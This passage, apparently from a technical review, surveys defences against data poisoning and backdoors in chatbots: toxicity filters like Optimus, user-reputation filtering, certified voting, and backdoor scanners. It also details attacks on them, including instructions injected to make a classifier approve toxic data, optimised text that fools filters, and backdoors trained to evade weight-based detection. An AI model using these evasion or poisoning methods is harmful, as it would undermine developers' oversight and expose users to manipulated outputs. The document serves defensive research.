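Optimus can still work when its classifier misses nearly all of a small part of the toxic data, as long as the classifier catches most of the rest. An attacker who knew which kind of abuse the classifier missed would mainly use that kind, and the 46% figure is the best available guide to what would happen then.

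Cheruvu and colleagues also compared Optimus with StarDSS, which scores each reply piece by piece during training and discourages the toxic pieces. With StarDSS, the RTR was still 54.3% on the harder set. But one training run failed altogether, and another produced a chatbot with a perplexity of about 229, so unstable training may explain the result as much as any weakness in the method.

### Attacks aimed at Optimus

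One of several attacks tested against Optimus used a language model to reword the toxic records to fool the refusal-based classifier. The attacker knew the questions used in Optimus but not exactly which model answers them. Rewording lowered recall by less than three percentage points, so this was a weak test of the filter.

In another test, the attacker added an instruction to each toxic record telling the classifier to approve it. Recall rose by about three points. Optimus puts its own question after the record. Without that precaution, recall would have fallen by about 38 points.

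An attacker with full access to the classifier did better, using a program to compute text that made the classifier approve toxic records. Recall fell by 52 points, but the RTR after the full defence was still only 7.9%, compared with 47.3% without it. This is the strongest evidence that the later steps can compensate when the classifier misses many toxic records.

The most harmful attack targeted the model that writes the replacements. The researchers got it to write toxic replacements for 10.54% of the contexts they tried, and the finished chatbot had an RTR of 17.3%, compared with 13.1% for clean data. Using stock apologies as replacements would have avoided this, since no model writes them.

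When the researchers reran the reworded attacks on DD-BART, they also tested Optimus. On toxic inputs, the RTR was 0.64% with Optimus, compared with 18.08% with the training and reply filters together. With the backdoor trigger, the figures were 0.04% and 15.56%. This is a large improvement, but the attacker had reworded the abuse to fool Unitary's classifier, not Optimus.

Optimus also depends on conditions that rewording tests don't cover. The developer must be able to trust the base model, the training process and the software that runs the finished chatbot. The classifier must also catch some of the toxic replies, or there is nothing to replace and there are no pairs for DPO. Optimus would therefore not work against the poison of Draganov and colleagues, which contains nothing toxic.

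### How hard should the tester try?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most tests of defences are too easy, because developers often try a defence on a fixed list of old attacks or run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

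Four of the defences were filters that check a model's input or output text. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful messages didn't look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless ones.

Attackers did better when they knew how a defence worked. Against a defence called MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. On a selection of tasks where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the more than 500 people who took part in a competition together solved every task.

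Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence secure, and that failing to break one is evidence of security only if the testers tried hard. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. They also warn that automatic judges of harmful output can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Their success rates don't apply directly to data poisoning. Their automated attackers could try repeatedly, and in the filter tests they received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who poisons training data may wait weeks for the next version of the chatbot and never learn which records the developer deleted.

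An attacker can rehearse in private against a public defence such as Optimus. The whole process takes about four hours on two graphics processors, so a full rehearsal is practical. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, the attacker who raised DD-BART's RTR to 36.72% was weak, using an off-the-shelf rewording program on its default settings and getting no feedback from the developer's filter. The attacker with full access to Optimus's classifier was much stronger, but optimised the added text only to fool the classifier, not to make the chatbot toxic after the replacements and DPO.

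## What protects a chatbot when the defender cannot recognise the attack?

A toxicity filter won't catch a false share price or a slight preference for one president. A developer who can't spot such poison can still control who contributes to training, limit how much a few examples can change the model, and examine the finished model. These defences need little or no judgement of content, but they depend on assumptions about the attacker, such as that accounts are hard to get or that poisoned examples are few.

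### Judging users by their record

Meta's researchers faced this problem in 2022, when the company was preparing to let the public teach a chatbot. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, then trained a small classifier on 200 of the labelled messages. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

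To find the trolls, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest, repeating this with different parts until every message had a prediction. They could then remove each label that disagreed with its prediction, remove every user with too many disagreements, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate.

| What the developer removed | Ordinary trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
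|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and labels | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, identified in advance | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users did worse than removing labels because even trolls got some labels right. A softer method gives each message $x$ a trust score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\bar{f}$$

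Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, $\bar{f}$ is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight each gets. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $f(x)$ is an inconclusive 0.6. If the user's other messages average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.45, and a developer with a threshold of 0.5 would drop the message. This method cut the error rate to 15% with ordinary trolls.

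Gaslight trolls send only abuse that is hard to recognise and mark all of it as safe. Every method that considered the user's record did worse against them than no filtering. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier never saw such messages with the right label.

Dialog-based learning resembles the gaslight case, because users don't label their own messages and the developer treats them all as acceptable. On 527 real messages from the public, Ju and colleagues had more success when they scored each message with a safety classifier trained on other data. With these scores, they identified bad messages better when they considered the user's other messages than when they judged each message alone. So a user's record can make up for a weak classifier, but only if the classifier recognises some of the abuse.

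### BlenderBot 3 and its successor

Those messages came from a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model did not learn live. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches after filtering the data by user, which leaves time to examine the data before it affects the model.

According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, about 30% of participants sent abuse or tried to trick the chatbot. Removing volunteers whose ratings looked unreliable raised the accuracy of a reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. Choosing trustworthy raters helped much more, as ratings from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8% even though there were only about a quarter as many.

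Meta also compared training on users' messages with training on the chatbot's replies. When the researchers added all users' messages as training targets, the share of the chatbot's replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. When they trained on the chatbot's replies, using the reward model's ratings, the share rose to 90.4%. The same reward model supplied the ratings and the grades, which probably inflates the 90.4% figure. Training on the chatbot's replies also leaves users in control of only the inputs, not the training targets.

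Abusive users often rated honestly. Crowdworkers agreed with 80.9% of the thumbs-up ratings from hostile conversations, compared with 91.7% of those from ordinary ones. Discarding the ratings of everyone who swore would lose many useful ones.

### Accounts, suppliers and fingerprints

Filtering by user relies on attackers keeping the same account and continuing to misbehave. Attackers can instead open a new account for each conversation, leaving no record to judge, or build a good record by behaving well for a month.

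A developer can cap the number of ratings that count from each account without having to identify any trolls. Hillel and colleagues' attack with false financial headlines used 100 ratings, so with a cap of five per account it would need 20 accounts. Getting that many would be difficult if each account needs a paid subscription, but trivial if a script can register thousands.

Provenance records extend the same idea to datasets. If a developer records who supplied each example and how they made it, one proven case of poisoning justifies removing everything from that supplier, including examples that look perfect. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the finished model, since their poison survived every content filter they tried. But the records help only if the developer has some reason to distrust the supplier.

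Integrity checks, such as the digital fingerprints published with some image datasets, catch changes made after a dataset's release. They work only if each file was clean when the dataset's maker took its fingerprint and the attacker can't alter the published list of fingerprints. A dataset that was poisoned from the start will pass the check.

### A guarantee from counting votes

*Certified* defences guarantee that no more than a stated number of poisoned examples can change a given answer, whatever those examples contain.

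Suppose a developer divides the training data into 50 parts, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote. On some question, 38 models choose answer A and 12 choose answer B. In the worst case, a single poisoned example in a part gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it. An attacker who corrupts 12 parts can then move 12 votes from A to B, but A still wins by 26 to 24. Corrupting a thirteenth part produces a tie.

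Each corrupted part takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by two. If the leader has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, the answer is safe against $k$ poisoned examples when

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

In the example the gap is 26, so $k$ can be 12 but not 13. If no more than 12 of the training examples are poisoned, the models' answer is the same as it would have been without them. The developer doesn't need to start with clean data.

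A developer could also put everything from one account into the same part. The guarantee would then depend on the number of malicious accounts instead of malicious messages, so an attacker who sent 10,000 messages from one account could still corrupt only one vote. This again depends on accounts being hard to get.

### From labels to text

Levine and Feizi devised this kind of voting for classifiers in 2020. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends it to models that write text. The attacker in this paper knows the model's architecture, the training data, the order of training and all the settings, and can change examples in any way, limited only by how many they can change.

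Text is harder to protect than a label because each token depends on the ones before it, so a change to one early word can alter everything that follows. Many such changes are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish *stability*, which means that the attacker can't change any token, from *validity*, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Poisoned data that makes a model begin its cleaning advice with "To" instead of "You" violates stability but hurts nobody, while poisoned data that makes it recommend mixing bleach with ammonia violates validity.

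A validity guarantee can cover more poisoned examples. If the attacker wants a harmful answer C that no model chose in the 38 to 12 vote, corrupting 18 parts still leaves A ahead of C by 20 to 18. The guarantee therefore covers 18 poisoned examples instead of 12.

The largest guarantee came from a test in which models chose which software tool to use. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call. That is about the most that 500 votes allow, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them at the same time would remove the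 delay but need far more hardware.

The guarantees for ordinary chatbot answers were much weaker. The researchers used preference tuning with 20 parts, so $k$ could never exceed 9. Against nine changed examples, the basic method guaranteed the first token of only 10% to 46% of answers and the validity of 26% to 55%, depending on the model. The study also reports validity above 90% at nine changes, but that figure applies to a batch of prompts as a whole, so it guarantees that most of them stay safe without identifying which.

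Voting also helped where no guarantee applied. Ghitu and Wicker used the attack from *POISONBENCH* to poison 10% of the preference data so that models would mention subjects such as Tesla and Starbucks. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but never more than 5.73% on the groups of 20. Each model in a group saw the same share of poisoned examples as a single model, but only about a twentieth as many. A planted word also had to win the vote at a particular point in a sentence, which is hard if the models word their answers differently.

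### Is 249 enough?

The next table compares the guarantees with the amounts of poison that researchers used in experiments.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Within 9? | Within 249? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: a chosen word in poems | 10 | No | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues: agreeing to harmful requests | About 50 | No | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues: misjudging texts about James Bond | 100 | No | Yes |
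| Hillel and colleagues: false headlines | 100 | No | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish, planted in pretraining | 250 | No | No, by one |
| Rando and Tramèr: a chatbot that answers harmful requests | More than 2,000 | No | No |
| Draganov and colleagues: a hidden preference | The whole dataset | No | No |

The "Yes" entries are optimistic. Sun and colleagues' training set had only 1,010 examples, so dividing it into 500 parts would leave about two for each model. Models will also agree on the next word of a poem far less often than on which tool to pick from a list. Pretraining data is plentiful, but a model pretrained on one five-hundredth of it would be much worse at everything.

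In each of Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, the models that voted together started from the same base model. If that base model contains a backdoor, whether from its publisher or from poisoned web pages, every voting model inherits it and all the votes may change together. The guarantee covers only the data that the developer divided among the voting models.

### Scanning the finished model

A buyer who has only the finished model can still check it for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner feeds the model the formatting markers from its chat template, which tends to make a backdoored model repeat some of its poisoned training examples. It then searches that text for phrases that act like triggers, which draw the model's attention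 away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would raise no false alarms in a test of that size about half the time. If that scanner checked 1,000 public models, only one of them backdoored, it would flag about 50 clean ones.

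Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. A planted insult might fit that description, but a general slant in political answers would not. The scanner may also work less well on triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. This experiment tested whether backdoored models reveal their backdoors in the text they generate, but it did not test the scanner itself.

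A defender who knows which behaviour to look for may still fail to find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the weights and knows the behaviour of concern, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The best method inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases.

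But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tried each candidate in the position used in training, advantages a real auditor would not have. One pass over the list takes 3.6 million replies, and a list of every pair of those tokens would have 576 million entries. False alarms were also common. On one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing. Also measuring how each candidate affects the model's internal workings removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers.

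One of the backdoors is meant to make a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, so there is no trigger word to find. The strongest version for each model worked 55% to 100% of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, because an auditor would already have to suspect the subject to find it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the model's weights, the base model it came from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's handling of each token and compares this with the clean versions. The comparison is essential because fine-tuning changes much the same tokens every time. In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers, and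 the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but correcting for the overall size of the changes eliminated both errors. When Khilar acted as an adaptive attacker by training eight models to score low on the measurement, the method missed the trigger in all eight. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not suffer. The experiments used a simple artificial task and no model above about half a billion parameters.

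In theory, how well an attacker can hide a backdoor also depends on their access to the model. Khilar reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. A model's publisher could in principle do this. An attacker who can only add training data needs the model to learn the trigger, and Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct whatever a model can learn this way.

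Auditors without the model's weights can only question it, which worked poorly on Draganov and colleagues' backdoor. Operators with the weights can monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers of this activity that detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave. Given one such case and one normal case, the classifiers scored the bad case higher more than 99% of the time. Operators can use these classifiers without knowing the trigger, but the published tests used models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

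### Which defences work against which attacker?

No defence in the table below works against every attacker. The defences in the middle column help only while the attacker stays within the limits given there.

| Attacker | Defences that still work | Defences that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Model publisher | Buying only from trusted publishers; scans, if the model is small and the publisher hasn't trained against them | Filtering or dividing the buyer's own data; a signature from a dishonest publisher |
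| Employee who edits the system prompt | Review of edits; monitoring of answers; publishing the prompt | Any check of the training data or the weights |
| Writer of fine-tuning data | Voting, if the poisoned examples are few; provenance records, once the supplier is under suspicion; content filters, if the poison is openly toxic | Content filters, if it looks harmless; voting, if the supplier wrote most of the data; fingerprints taken after the poisoning |
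| Chatting user, under dialog-based learning | Training on the chatbot's replies instead; filtering by user and caps, if accounts are costly; replacing toxic replies | Filtering by user, if the attacker has many accounts or a good record |
| Rating user | Caps, if accounts are costly; relying on paid raters | Toxicity filters, if the planted claim is false but polite |
| Web poster | Fingerprints and delayed snapshots, for maintained datasets; removing comment sections; clean fine-tuning, for some planted biases | Fingerprints, for pages poisoned before anyone collected them; voting among models that share a base model; clean fine-tuning, for some backdoors |
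| User at answering time | Filters on replies, against attackers who make little effort | Every defence of the training data; scans for backdoors |
| Outsider whose text the chatbot reads | Restricting sources; separating instructions from data, on some models; asking the user before saving a note | Every defence of the training data; separating instructions from data, if the text is only a false claim |
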